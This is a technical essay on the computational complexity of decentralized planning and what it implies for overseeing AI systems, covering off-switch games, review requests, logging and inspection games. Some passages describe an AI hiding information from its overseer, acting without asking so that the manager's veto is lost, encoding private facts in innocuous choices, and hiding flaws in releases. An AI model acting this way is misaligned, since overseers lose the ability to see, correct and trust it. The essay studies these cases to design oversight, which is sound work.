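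The game's description has to stay short, so its states cannot record the two squares, and only the parties remember the coordinates. The states record only the latest digit, the number of digits so far, and whether the squares still look equal or adjacent. Checking that one number exceeds another by one takes almost no memory if the numbers arrive least significant digit first, because the check only has to track the carry.

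The game would be trivial for a single party who saw both squares, because it could use the rules to pick two tiles that suit that one pair. But the manager doesn't know which square the AI has seen. Her tile must fit the one the AI would choose on the same square and on each neighbouring square, even though the AI saw at most one of these squares, and probably none. Her choice therefore depends on what the AI would have done after observations it never made, and those choices depend in turn on her own choices elsewhere on the board.

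In this version, neither party sees whether the squares are adjacent. Bernstein and colleagues later proved that the problem remains NEXP-complete for two parties even if their combined observations always reveal the whole state, so the difficulty does not depend on facts hidden from both. Their revised game makes each party repeat its coordinates after naming a tile, and checks one digit of each without revealing in advance which one. The manager and the AI may thus know everything relevant between them and still face a planning problem this hard.

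The coordinator that simplified assistance games helps less here, because each decision rule must list an action for every private history. After ten binary signals, a party has 1,024 possible histories and, with two actions, 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows more generally that no polynomial-time procedure can turn every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class.

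### Approximate plans and single decisions

An overseer might settle for a nearly optimal plan. The tiling game doesn't show that finding one is hard, because a pair of policies that breaks the rules for only one pair of squares loses about 10⁻¹²⁰ on average. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) fills much of this gap by establishing complexity bounds on coordination that approximation cannot lower. It models the parties as provers in a multi-prover protocol, where a weak verifier questions several powerful provers separately and compares their answers. With two provers, such protocols capture exactly the problems in NEXP.

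Planning can also be hard over short horizons. Suppose the AI chooses one of two queues for retried charges, and the manager chooses one of the same two for refunds. The AI knows whether the bank is running late, and the manager knows whether the shop is about to start a sale. They should use the same queue to keep the accounts simple, unless the bank is running late and a sale is about to start. In that case one queue would overflow, so they should use different ones.

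No pair of rules works in all four situations. Suppose both use queue 1 when the bank is on time and there is no sale. The AI must also use queue 1 when the bank is late, because there may be no sale. The manager must also use queue 1 during a sale, because the bank may be on time. So when the bank is late during a sale, both use queue 1 and it overflows. They can succeed in at most three of the four situations, though a single phone call would let them succeed in all four.

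Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, analysed the general case of such "silent coordination". Each party makes one observation and one decision, and a table lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for each pair of observations. Checking whether some pair of decision rules always succeeds takes polynomial time if each party has two options, because each choice forces others in a chain, as in the queue example. If one party has three options, the problem is NP-complete. When perfect success is impossible, finding the rules that succeed most often is NP-hard even with two options each. The same holds for the team decision problem, in which the parties minimize an expected cost, even if every cost is 0 or 1.

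They also studied two sensors that each send one bit to a centre, which must decide between two hypotheses. The best rules are hard to find even when the combined readings would identify the true hypothesis with certainty. The problem becomes easy if the readings are statistically independent given the true hypothesis. Each sensor then needs only a threshold, so a sensor with N possible readings has N + 1 candidate rules instead of 2ᴺ. If an overseer relies on two monitors that read the same logs, the monitors are unlikely to be independent in this way.

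These problems are NP-hard rather than NEXP-hard because their input lists every possible observation, so a decision rule is no longer than the input. In a Dec-POMDP, a decision rule can be exponentially longer than the input.

Improving one side's rule at a time until neither side can do better alone can produce a pair of rules far from the best one. For example, if two parties earn 1 when both choose queue 1, 5 when both choose queue 2, and nothing otherwise, neither gains by being the only one to leave queue 1. Tsitsiklis and Athans say the problem is hard because, although pairs that neither side can improve alone may be fairly easy to find, no simple test shows whether one of them is optimal. They recommend letting the parties exchange messages even when they could coordinate without them, because the messages can save a great deal of computation beforehand.

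### Actions that also carry information

Control theorists met the same difficulty in a problem with only two decisions and no complicated dynamics. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, considered a quantity x₀ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A first controller sees x₀ exactly and moves it to x₁, at a cost of k²(x₁ − x₀)². A second controller sees only y = x₁ + v, where v is noise with variance 1, and makes an estimate u of x₁. The two want to minimize

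E[k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − u)²].

If the second controller also knew x₀, the first could leave x₀ unchanged and the total cost would be zero. More generally, when each decision-maker knows everything the earlier ones knew, the best rules for problems of this type are linear (strictly, linear plus a constant) and easy to compute. Many researchers had conjectured that linear rules were always best.

Let k = 0.1 and σ = 10. The best linear rules barely move x₀ and have an expected cost of 0.99, nearly all of it from the second controller's error. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller makes the result easier for the second to identify by moving every positive x₀ to exactly 10 and every negative one to exactly −10. The second controller can then tell 10 from −10 almost without error, despite noise of size 1. The movements have an expected cost of 0.404, so the total falls by more than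 half.

The choice of rule also changes what the second controller should infer from its reading. If it reads 9.3, its best estimate is about 9.2 under the linear rule, but under the alternative the true value is almost certainly 10. The second controller therefore has to know where the first would have put x₁ for every other starting value, and the first must choose its rule with those interpretations in mind. An AI that sees a payment system in full is in a similar position to the first controller if its manager sees only a rough dashboard. It might do best to keep the system in a few standard configurations that the manager can tell apart, even where a slightly different setting would run better.

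Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair of rules exists but did not find it, and noted that rules with more than two levels improve on his example. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, explained some of the later failures to find it by proving that the discrete version is NP-complete. They also gave evidence that continuous team problems have no efficient algorithm, so the difficulty does not come merely from making the problem discrete. Numerical solutions by Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, are consistent with Witsenhausen's finding that linear rules are best for some values of k and σ and nonlinear ones for others. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) studies where the boundary between those values lies.

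### A loyal assistant may hide information

In a partially observable assistance game, the human and the AI may each see only part of the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines this game as a two-party Dec-POMDP in which only the human observes the reward parameter θ. Every two-party Dec-POMDP is a special case in which θ has one possible value, so finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard. By comparison, the problem is in PSPACE for short-horizon games in which only the human's preferences are private.

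By their definition, the AI has no private information if the human can work out the AI's observation from her own, meaning that some function f satisfies f(o_H) = o_A whenever the human observes o_H and the AI observes o_A. In that case, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never interferes with the human's observations. An action interferes if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but give her strictly more information. Extra information can't leave a rational human worse off, because she can always act as if she had seen less.

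One of their examples concerns CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its graphics chips. An AI tries to install it on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log she should not run it, so the pair earns nothing. If the AI turns logging on, she runs it only after a success and the average reward is 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its own failures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, can instead reward hiding them. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, discusses such deceptive failures together with observation interference.

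The result changes if the AI has private information. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which ones are compatible with the other software. The AI cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a human who chooses at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the AI removes the four incompatible versions, she always succeeds. Emmons and colleagues proved that in some games every optimal pair of policies requires this kind of interference, even though the AI fully shares the human's goal.

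Removing versions from the list hides information if we consider the action alone. But a manager who knows the AI's rule can infer that every version left is compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids interference when the human interprets each observation in light of the AI's whole policy. This is reassuring only if the manager knows the policy, because otherwise she cannot tell whether the AI shortened the list to help her or to hide an option from her.

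If the AI can send the human unlimited messages without time or effort on either side, it also has no need to signal by hiding things. In practice, reading messages takes time, and the human may not understand them. Human error gives the AI a separate reason to hide information. Suppose one of two command options is worthless and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better. If the human chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(value), she earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary helps because she makes many of her mistakes when the stakes are low, and it keeps her from knowing when they are.

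### Deferring to an off switch

Private information also affects whether an AI should let a human stop it. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the AI knows, and an AI that wants to satisfy her preferences loses nothing by letting her decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives each side its own observations. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action.

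In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the rewards for running the code are as follows.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human approves only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. Under the best plan, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. A human who receives a request then knows that the code is modern.

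If the AI's observations reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's observations reveal, there is an optimal plan in which the AI always waits. The same is true if the AI can send her its whole observation. Garber and colleagues proved that adding a narrower channel can make the AI defer less.

A release decision at the shop shows how this happens. The AI knows whether the patch it has written is general, for card payments or for bank transfers. The manager knows whether it is an audit day, a busy day for cards or a busy day for transfers. All nine combinations are equally likely.

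| | General patch | Card patch | Transfer patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit day | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Busy day for cards | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Busy day for transfers | +2 | −2 | +4 |

If the AI cannot send messages, it does best by always asking. The manager refuses on audit days and approves otherwise, for an average of 8/9. If the AI can attach one of two labels to its request, the best plan uses them to distinguish the card patch from the transfer patch, so the manager can release each only on the right day. No label is left for the general patch, so the AI releases it without asking, even on audit days. The average rises to 11/9, but the manager loses her veto over a third of the releases. With a third label, the AI can ask every time again, and the average is 12/9.

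Giving the human better observations, or the AI worse ones, can also lead the AI to defer less. These effects of information persist even if the human draws no conclusions from the AI's decision to wait. In each case, the plan with less deference earns a higher reward. Whether that is better for the human depends on whether the reward includes everything she cares about, and Garber and colleagues warn that it may not. If a manager values her veto for reasons the reward leaves out, a better dashboard or a small message box may not preserve it.

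### A request for review that means something

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) quantifies the value of an AI's request for review. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, which the human operator cannot see from the floor. The operator knows how much she values speed and safety, but the robot does not.

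If the bracket is damaged, the stack topples with probability 0.7, the item falls with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing happens immediately. The operator values these outcomes at −1,000, −700 and 0, so the expected reward is −840. If the bracket is sound, a fast pick worth 500 has probability 0.8, a slightly misaligned one worth 200 has probability 0.15, and an ordinary one worth 0 has probability 0.05. The expected reward is then 430. Neither party can compute either expected reward alone, because the robot knows the probabilities and the operator knows the values.

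The bracket is damaged with probability 0.30. From the operator's position, the proposal is worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49,

so she would let it go ahead. A request for review costs 100, and if she attaches no meaning to it, she still relies on her estimate of +49 and approves. The robot can foresee this, so it saves the 100 and does not ask. When the bracket is damaged, the robot knows it and pulls down the stack anyway.

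Now suppose that both understand a request to mean that the bracket is damaged. An operator with these values then stops the robot, which avoids a loss of 840. The robot considers it equally likely that she is a different type of person, one who would want the item even then, in which case asking only wastes 100. The expected gain over never asking is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

The request is useful only because the robot makes it selectively. If the robot asked every time, the operator would learn nothing from a request, she would return to her estimate of +49, and the team would lose 100 in each round. Under the shared convention, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability that she would want to stop exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. The probability of damage affects the size of the gain but not this threshold. Without the convention, the operator intervenes only if she thinks the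 probability of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. At or below that probability, the robot may know of a danger she would want to avoid and have no useful way to warn her.

Repetition can help an operator who starts without the convention. In this example, a stack topples or an item falls only if the bracket is damaged, so she can infer the damage from one such accident, but only after it has happened. The robot can also adopt a policy of asking only when the bracket is damaged. If she learns what the request means but reacts one round late, the robot loses reward on the request she ignores and gains from the next round onward. With future rewards discounted by a factor γ per round, always asking when there is damage beats never asking if the probability that she would want to stop exceeds about 0.12/γ.

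Tong obtains these exact thresholds by modeling the problem as a contextual bandit, in which each round presents a fresh situation that does not depend on earlier actions. A toppled stack never blocks the aisle for the next pick, and a rushed software change never makes later changes riskier. What each side has learned about the other still carries over. Tong leaves open the version with persistent consequences, in which a request would simultaneously affect the future state of the warehouse, both sides' later beliefs and the later chances to correct a mistake.

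Even for a single round, the general solution searches over every combination of a set of robot types that might ask and a set of human types that might intervene. Two types on each side give 16 combinations, and twenty on each side give about a trillion. The warehouse example is easy because the robot's private knowledge is only whether one bracket is sound. An AI that has read a year of payment logs may have far more to convey with the same request.

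## Planning theorems: sharing rules that lower the cost

Joint planning in a general Dec-POMDP takes so much computation because each side may keep its observations to itself for the whole task. Real overseers and AIs can often share information during the task. For example, the AI can hand over its logs every hour, and the manager can put the bank contract in a shared folder. How much this reduces the computation depends on which facts the two sides share, how soon they share them, and whether one side's actions affect what the other sees.

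### A coordinator who sees only the shared record

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed what is now called the common-information method, a general way to exploit shared facts. Suppose the manager and the AI both see a status page that shows whether the bank is up or down. Each also sees one private on-off signal and chooses between two actions. A rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of public and private signal, so each side has 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and there are 256 possible pairs of rules.

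The coordinator from assistance games now sees only the status page. For each reading, it gives each side a prescription, a smaller rule that turns a private signal into an action. Each side has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs per reading. What the two sides would do when the bank is down doesn't affect their reward when it is up, so the coordinator can treat the two readings separately. It can then find the best of the 256 pairs of full rules with only 16 + 16 = 32 evaluations.

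A public fact adds far less computation than a private one. With ten on-off items on the status page, the coordinator evaluates 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 pairs of prescriptions, rather than all 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pairs of complete rules. If each side instead has ten private signals, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible prescriptions for every reading of the page.

The method extends to tasks with many steps. Each side keeps a private memory, and a fixed protocol determines which entries it copies to a shared memory after each step. The shared memory keeps every entry. The coordinator then faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the state of the world and the contents of the private memories. Its actions are pairs of prescriptions, and its observations are the new entries in the shared memory. Assistance games are the special case where θ is the only private item.

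Nayyar and colleagues proved that some optimal plan uses the shared memory only through the coordinator's belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. The two sides have to adopt this simplification together, because if the manager's choices depended on an old detail in the shared memory, the AI might need the same detail to predict her. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) lists earlier uses of the approach for particular sharing rules, such as delayed and periodic sharing.

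### When beliefs depend on past policies

The coordinator's problem can still be very large, because its belief may depend on the prescriptions it gave earlier. For example, suppose the bank is late on one day in five. On Monday the AI sees whether the bank is late, and either retries a failed charge or waits. On Tuesday the manager, who saw only the AI's action, decides whether to send customers a warning. The warning earns 1 if the bank was late and loses 1 if it was not.

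Suppose the AI waited. If its rule was to wait only when the bank is late, the bank was certainly late, and she should send the warning. If its rule was to wait every day, the probability that the bank was late is still 0.2, and she should not send it.

Dynamic programming starts from the last step, so it works out Tuesday's decision before choosing Monday's rule. It must therefore solve Tuesday's problem for every belief that some Monday rule could produce. After a wait, there are only three such beliefs here (0, 0.2 and 1). If the AI sees ten on-off facts instead of one, there can be as many as 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 beliefs.

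Now suppose the manager sees Monday's log before she decides. If the log shows that the bank was late and the AI waited, she knows the bank was late, whatever rule the AI followed. There are only four possible logs, so a planner can solve Tuesday's problem once for each and use the four resulting values to choose the AI's best action on Monday.

Beliefs with this property are called strategy-independent. Let c be the common information, s the state and p the private information of both sides. Then P(s, p | c) must be the same under all past policies that could have produced c. An overseer who cannot see the AI's plan also benefits, because she can interpret the shared record correctly without knowing which policy the AI was following. She still needs the policy to predict what the AI will do next.

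Beliefs tend to be strategy-independent if nobody can affect another party's observations while hiding the information they acted on. In a quasi-classical information structure, anyone affected by another party's action knows what that party knew when acting. In a strictly quasi-classical structure, they also know the action. Ho and Chu studied such structures in 1972 for linear systems with normally distributed noise and quadratic costs, where these structures guarantee that linear rules are optimal. Witsenhausen's counterexample is not quasi-classical, because the second controller's reading depends on how the first controller responded to x₀, but the second controller never learns x₀.

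Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, proved that a strictly quasi-classical structure has strategy-independent beliefs, under some conditions on what the parties observe and share. The converse holds if no party forgets anything. If a structure is quasi-classical but not strictly so, a planner can add the missing actions to the shared record, solve the easier problem and translate the solution back without loss. This works because anyone who knows the AI's policy and what it knew can calculate what it did.

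Assistance games are not quasi-classical, because the manager's actions affect what the AI sees but the AI doesn't know θ. What the AI should infer about θ depends on her policy, so the two need a convention for what her signals mean.

### Full sharing and short delays

If both sides share everything immediately, joint planning becomes a POMDP, which is PSPACE-complete over short horizons. If the shared observations also reveal the state, it becomes an MDP, which is tractable. Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if free messages can put the parties in this position, they do best to communicate constantly. In the shop, the AI would have to stream everything it reads, and the manager would have to write down everything she knows, including θ.

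With a one-step delay, only each side's latest observation is private, and all earlier observations and actions are in the shared record. This structure is strictly quasi-classical, because by the time a side's action affects anyone, what that side knew when it acted is in the record. The coordinator must still choose a pair of prescriptions at every step, which is the single-decision problem that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved NP-hard.

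Longer delays make planning much harder. If each side sees one on-off signal per step and shares it s steps later, each has 2^s possible private histories and, with two actions, 2^(2^s) prescriptions. That is 4 prescriptions for a delay of one step and about 4.3 billion for a delay of five. Even a two-step delay breaks the quasi-classical condition in general, because the AI's action today can change what the manager sees tomorrow, but she learns the reasons for it only the day after. Liu and colleagues allow longer delays when nobody's actions affect the state, or when a single party controls the state and shares its own observations immediately.

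Delay should therefore be measured against how quickly the AI's actions reach the manager. A nightly log is prompt for a manager who looks at the payment system once each morning, after reading the log, but very late for one who watches a live dashboard while the AI handles thousands of retries.

### One side sees everything the other sees

The earlier queue problem had no perfect solution because only the AI knew whether the bank was late and only the manager knew whether a sale was about to start. If the manager can also see the bank's status, the AI can always use queue 1. She then uses queue 1 as well, except when the bank is late and a sale is about to start.

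In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) used this pattern to separate decisions that a planner would otherwise have to make together. For each observation the less informed side might have, the planner tries each action that side could take. The better informed side knows that observation and can work out the action, so the planner can choose the better informed side's best reply separately in every situation. Suppose the AI sees one of twenty signals, the manager sees that signal and one of twenty others, and each has two actions. The planner needs 20 × 2 × 20 × 2 = 1,600 evaluations to find the best of 2⁴²⁰ pairs of rules. Peralez and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues (2020) with a similar result for two parties.

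Their own theorem covers chains of command in which each member sees everything that the member below sees and does. One example is a convoy of self-driving vehicles in which each passes all its data to the one behind. In an AI version, several software agents would report to a lead agent, which would report to the manager. In such chains, the computation needed to plan a single step grows linearly with the number of parties, actions and situations to consider, whereas earlier methods needed a double-exponential amount.

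The number of situations still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two parties, two signals and two actions each, the main factor in the running time is 2²³, or about 8.4 million, for five steps and 2⁴³ for ten. The corresponding factor for the standard method is 2^1,048,576 at five steps. The growth remains because the better informed side can act on private facts and so change what the other side sees, so the structure is generally not quasi-classical.

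The planner saves the same amount of computation whether the AI or the manager is better informed. Which side knows more still matters for oversight, because Garber and colleagues' guarantee that the AI can always wait for approval without loss holds only if the manager knows everything the AI knows. If the AI sees everything the manager sees plus a year of logs, the best plan may be easy to compute but still have the AI act without asking.

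### Separate areas of work

Sharing is less important if neither side can affect what the other sees. In the earlier example, the AI handles retries, the manager handles refunds, and neither affects the other's work, so the problem splits into two MDPs if the total reward is the sum of the two parts. But the rewards may not add up this way, because a customer who hears from both on the same day might get annoyed.

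Goldman and Zilberstein proved that this problem is NP-complete if the two sides' observations together reveal the whole state. It is easier than a general Dec-POMDP because each side can forget its history and act only on its current local state and the time. With ten local states and five steps, such a policy needs 50 entries, while one that depended on the whole sequence of local states could need 111,110. Becker and colleagues' 2003 coverage-set algorithm finds optimal plans for problems of this type, including those where overlapping work is worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

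Planning takes polynomial time if the two sides have a single joint goal and every action costs the same, because each side can then take the quickest route to its own part of the goal. With several possible goals, the same approach works if neither side ever benefits from switching goals midway. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independence helps at all when the combined observations do not reveal the state.

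Since neither side affects what the other sees, these problems are quasi-classical even if the two never communicate. They are also NP-complete, so a quasi-classical structure doesn't guarantee a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Informative observations

A good sharing rule may also fail to make planning tractable because the shared observations reveal too little. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, proved that in games where the parties share part of their history, computing even an approximate equilibrium remains PSPACE-hard if the game has only a favourable sharing rule or only informative observations.

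With full sharing alone, the problem is still an ordinary POMDP, and the observations may reveal little about its state. Without sharing, informative observations may go to the party who cannot use them. For example, if the AI has excellent sensors but cannot report what they show, and only the manager's decisions matter, she faces a POMDP by herself.

The measure of informativeness is γ-observability. Let b and b′ be two beliefs about the state, and let Oᵀb be the probabilities of the possible joint observations when the state follows b. The game is γ-observable if, at every step and for all b and b′,

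‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and γ is above zero. In other words, people who disagree about the state must also disagree about what they expect to observe.

For example, suppose a sensor reports the bank's true status with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks "late" or "on time" at random. One person thinks the bank is late with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.5. Summed over the two statuses, their beliefs differ by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The first person expects a reading of "late" with probability 0.74 and the second with probability 0.5, so their predictions differ by 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. That is 0.6 times 0.8, so this sensor has γ = 0.6. A sensor that always shows the same reading has γ = 0.

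Informative signals gradually correct a wrong starting belief, so a planner can discard old entries in the shared record with little loss of accuracy. With two signals and two actions on each side, there are 16 combinations per step and about 1.1 trillion possible ten-step histories, but a window of the last three steps has only 4,096 possibilities. The necessary window grows logarithmically with the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, so the running time is quasi-polynomial.

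The bound can still be very large if the sensors are poor. When the parties must also learn how the game works, Liu and Zhang's bound is the number of joint actions and observations raised to a power proportional to γ⁻⁴, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving γ multiplies that exponent by at least 16.

### Equilibria and best joint plans

With both ingredients, Liu and Zhang's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium. If the parties' rewards are identical or exactly opposed, this is a Nash equilibrium, the kind described earlier. For other rewards, it is a weaker kind in which a shared random signal may coordinate the parties. But even when the parties share a reward, an equilibrium can be a poor plan, as when two parties settle on the worse of two queues.

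To find the best joint plan, the algorithm must choose the best pair of prescriptions at each step, which is NP-hard even for two parties. Liu and Zhang identified extra conditions that make this step easy. All the sharing rules below allow quasi-polynomial algorithms for approximate equilibria in γ-observable games. The last column lists the additional assumptions for finding a nearly optimal joint plan.

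| Sharing rule | What stays private | Extra condition for a nearly optimal joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides share everything at once | Nothing | None |
| One side shares at once, the other one step later | The other side's latest observation | None |
| Both sides share one step later | Each side's latest observation | Each side has its own local state, observations and rewards |
| One side controls the state and shares at once, the other shares its observations d steps later | The other side's last d observations | The reward is a sum of one part per side |
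| Nobody controls the state, and both sides share their observations d steps later | Each side's last d observations | The reward is a sum of one part per side |

The delay d must be constant or grow at most logarithmically with the horizon. In the second row, one side always knows everything the other knows, so the planner can use the same sequential method as in a chain of command. The one-step delay also makes the beliefs strategy-independent. An AI and its manager fit this row if the AI shares its observations immediately and the manager discloses, one step later, everything she knows that affects the reward. If θ stayed private permanently, the problem would again be an assistance game.

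### Choosing what to report

These results assume that a fixed protocol determines what enters the shared record. Liu and colleagues studied a setting where, at each step after the fixed sharing, each party also chooses which further items to send and incurs a penalty for sending them. A plan must then specify what to send as well as how to act.

If the fixed sharing leaves a structure that is not quasi-classical, finding a nearly optimal plan is PSPACE-hard, even when the joint observations are informative. In the proof, one party faces an arbitrary POMDP while the others have good sensors. Sending anything incurs a penalty of 1, but the total reward is at most 1/2, so the best plan is never to communicate, and having the option does not make planning easier.

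Starting from a quasi-classical structure does not guarantee that planning is tractable either. Suppose the AI can explain a failed charge with either of two log files, and the manager can explain her wishes with either of two documents. Any combination would give them the information they need, but the cost of handling it depends on what each has just observed privately. Each must choose what to send without knowing the other's observation, which is again the team decision problem of Tsitsiklis and Athans. Liu and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the choice of what to report may depend on private information.

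The difficulty disappears if this choice depends only on the common information. For example, an AI could send the last hour's log whenever the shared record shows a failed charge, but not whenever its private data look worrying. The log itself may contain any amount of private information, because the restriction applies only to the decision to send it.

Liu and colleagues need two more conditions. First, the plan must ignore past actions that have no effect on the state, because the AI could otherwise encode private facts in a harmless choice such as the name of a temporary file. Second, any difference in the state must show up in the other parties' observations, so that no one can change the state without leaving them some evidence. The problem is NP-hard without the first condition and PSPACE-hard without the second. With both, nearly optimal plans can be found in quasi-polynomial time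 for eight fixed sharing rules, most of which need additional conditions like those in the table.

They also tried a learning version on two small benchmark problems in which both sides already shared everything with a one-step delay. In a ten-step game about finding which of two doors hides a tiger, the pair scored 3.31 without further messages, 3.69 after a penalty of 0.01 for each item sent, and 3.87 with free and complete sharing. In a game where two robots meet on a small grid, the corresponding scores were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. Extra information cannot lower the value of the best plan, so the 0.15 probably reflects the difficulty of learning a good plan from so much information.

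### Designing an AI's logs and reports

For the shop, these theorems favour automatic logs over reports that the AI chooses to write. The log should record what the AI observed as well as what it did, since "the code waited" means little to a manager who does not know what conditions make it wait. The log should reach her before the effects of the actions it describes do. Any further reports should follow triggers that both she and the AI can see, such as a failed charge, a refund above some amount or the end of the hour.

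This is harder when communication is costly. A log the manager never reads is not common information, however promptly it arrives. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding messages with a cost left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied. Software could read the log for her and keep the coordinator's belief up to date. If the observations are informative, it would need only the recent entries. She would then depend on the software having a correct model of the payment system.

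Automatic reports can also waste effort. In Tong's warehouse, a robot that requested review only when the shelf bracket was damaged gained 96 per round over one that never asked. If the robot instead attached its bracket reading to every proposal, at a cost of c per round, the gain would be

0.30 × 0.5 × 840 − c = 126 − c.

Automatic reporting is therefore better only if each reading costs less than 30 to send and read. If each reading costs 100, as a request for review does, the gain falls to 26. The selective rule is easy to find here because it depends on one private fact. The NP-hardness result concerns the general case, where the AI has many facts and the manager's private information also affects which are worth sending.

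The case for fixed triggers is stronger if the AI may not share the manager's goal. Under a selective rule, she cannot tell whether the AI is silent because nothing is wrong or because it is hiding something. If the rule is fixed, she can tell from the shared record when a report is due and can notice if it is missing. She may still receive a false report, unless software that the AI cannot alter writes the log.

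## Game theorems: the AI may oppose the overseer

The planning theorems assumed that the AI wants what the overseer wants. The game theorems cover the case where it may want her to fail. The extreme case is a zero-sum game, in which every gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. Few AIs would oppose an overseer so completely, but a policy that limits her losses against such an AI also limits them against any other AI with the same options.

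### A two-day inspection game

The AI submits one release on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the manager has time to review only one. An opposed AI hides a flaw in one release without knowing which one she will review. If she reviews the flawed release, she always finds the flaw and the shop loses nothing. Otherwise, the shop loses 9 from a Monday flaw or 6 from a Tuesday flaw.

If she always reviews Monday's release, the AI can put the flaw in Tuesday's, and she loses 6. If she always reviews Tuesday's, she can lose 9. She can do better by choosing at random. If she reviews Monday's release with probability p, she loses 9(1 − p) on average from a Monday flaw and 6p from a Tuesday flaw. These losses both equal 3.6 at p = 0.6, and any other p makes one of them larger. Choosing p = 0.6 is therefore her maximin policy, the one with the best worst case.

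This guarantee doesn't depend on the AI's plan. The manager loses 3.6 on average whether the AI always sabotages Monday's release, always sabotages Tuesday's or tosses a coin, and she loses nothing if it is honest. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) point out in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* that any policy other than a maximin one risks a worse result. So the manager can compute her best guarantee without knowing the plan. If she did know it, she could review the right release and lose nothing.

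### Linear programming on the game tree

Larger games have too many policies to compare one by one. Suppose any one of twenty alarms may go off, and the manager has two possible responses to each. She then has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, even though she makes only one decision per game.

Theorists write such a game as a tree whose branches are the possible courses of events. An information set groups the points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart. A player has perfect recall if she never forgets anything she knew or did. Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that when both players of a zero-sum game have perfect recall, an algorithm can find a maximin policy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel later gave a more practical linear program. Miltersen and Sørensen extend it in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*.

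That program uses the sequence form, which assigns a weight to each sequence of a player's own moves instead of a probability to each complete policy. With twenty alarms, the manager has 40 one-move sequences. In the inspection game, she reviews or waits on Monday, and if she waited, she reviews or skips on Tuesday. The weights r satisfy

r(review) + r(wait) = 1,
r(wait, review) + r(wait, skip) = r(wait).

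She then minimizes the loss v subject to

v ≥ 9 · r(wait),
v ≥ 6 · (r(review) + r(wait, skip)).

The weight r(wait, skip) is the probability of waiting multiplied by the probability of skipping after a wait. A linear program can't handle a product of two unknowns, so the sequence form treats the product as one unknown. Perfect recall makes this possible because only one sequence of her own moves leads to each of her information sets. The probability of a move there is therefore the weight of the sequence ending in that move divided by the weight of the sequence leading to it. The solution has r(review) = 0.6 and r(wait) = r(wait, review) = 0.4, so if she waits on Monday, she always reviews on Tuesday.

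Planning against an opposed AI can thus be easier than planning with a loyal one. Let x be the manager's weights, y the AI's, and A the table of rewards, so that the expected reward is xᵀAy. Against an opponent, she maximizes the minimum of xᵀAy over y. That minimum is a concave function of x, so if no small change improves her policy, it is optimal. If the two share a reward, they maximize over x and y together, and the function can have many separate peaks. In the two-queue example, the pair could settle on the worse queue. This is why even a single shared-reward decision with private information on both sides is NP-hard, while its zero-sum counterpart is in P.

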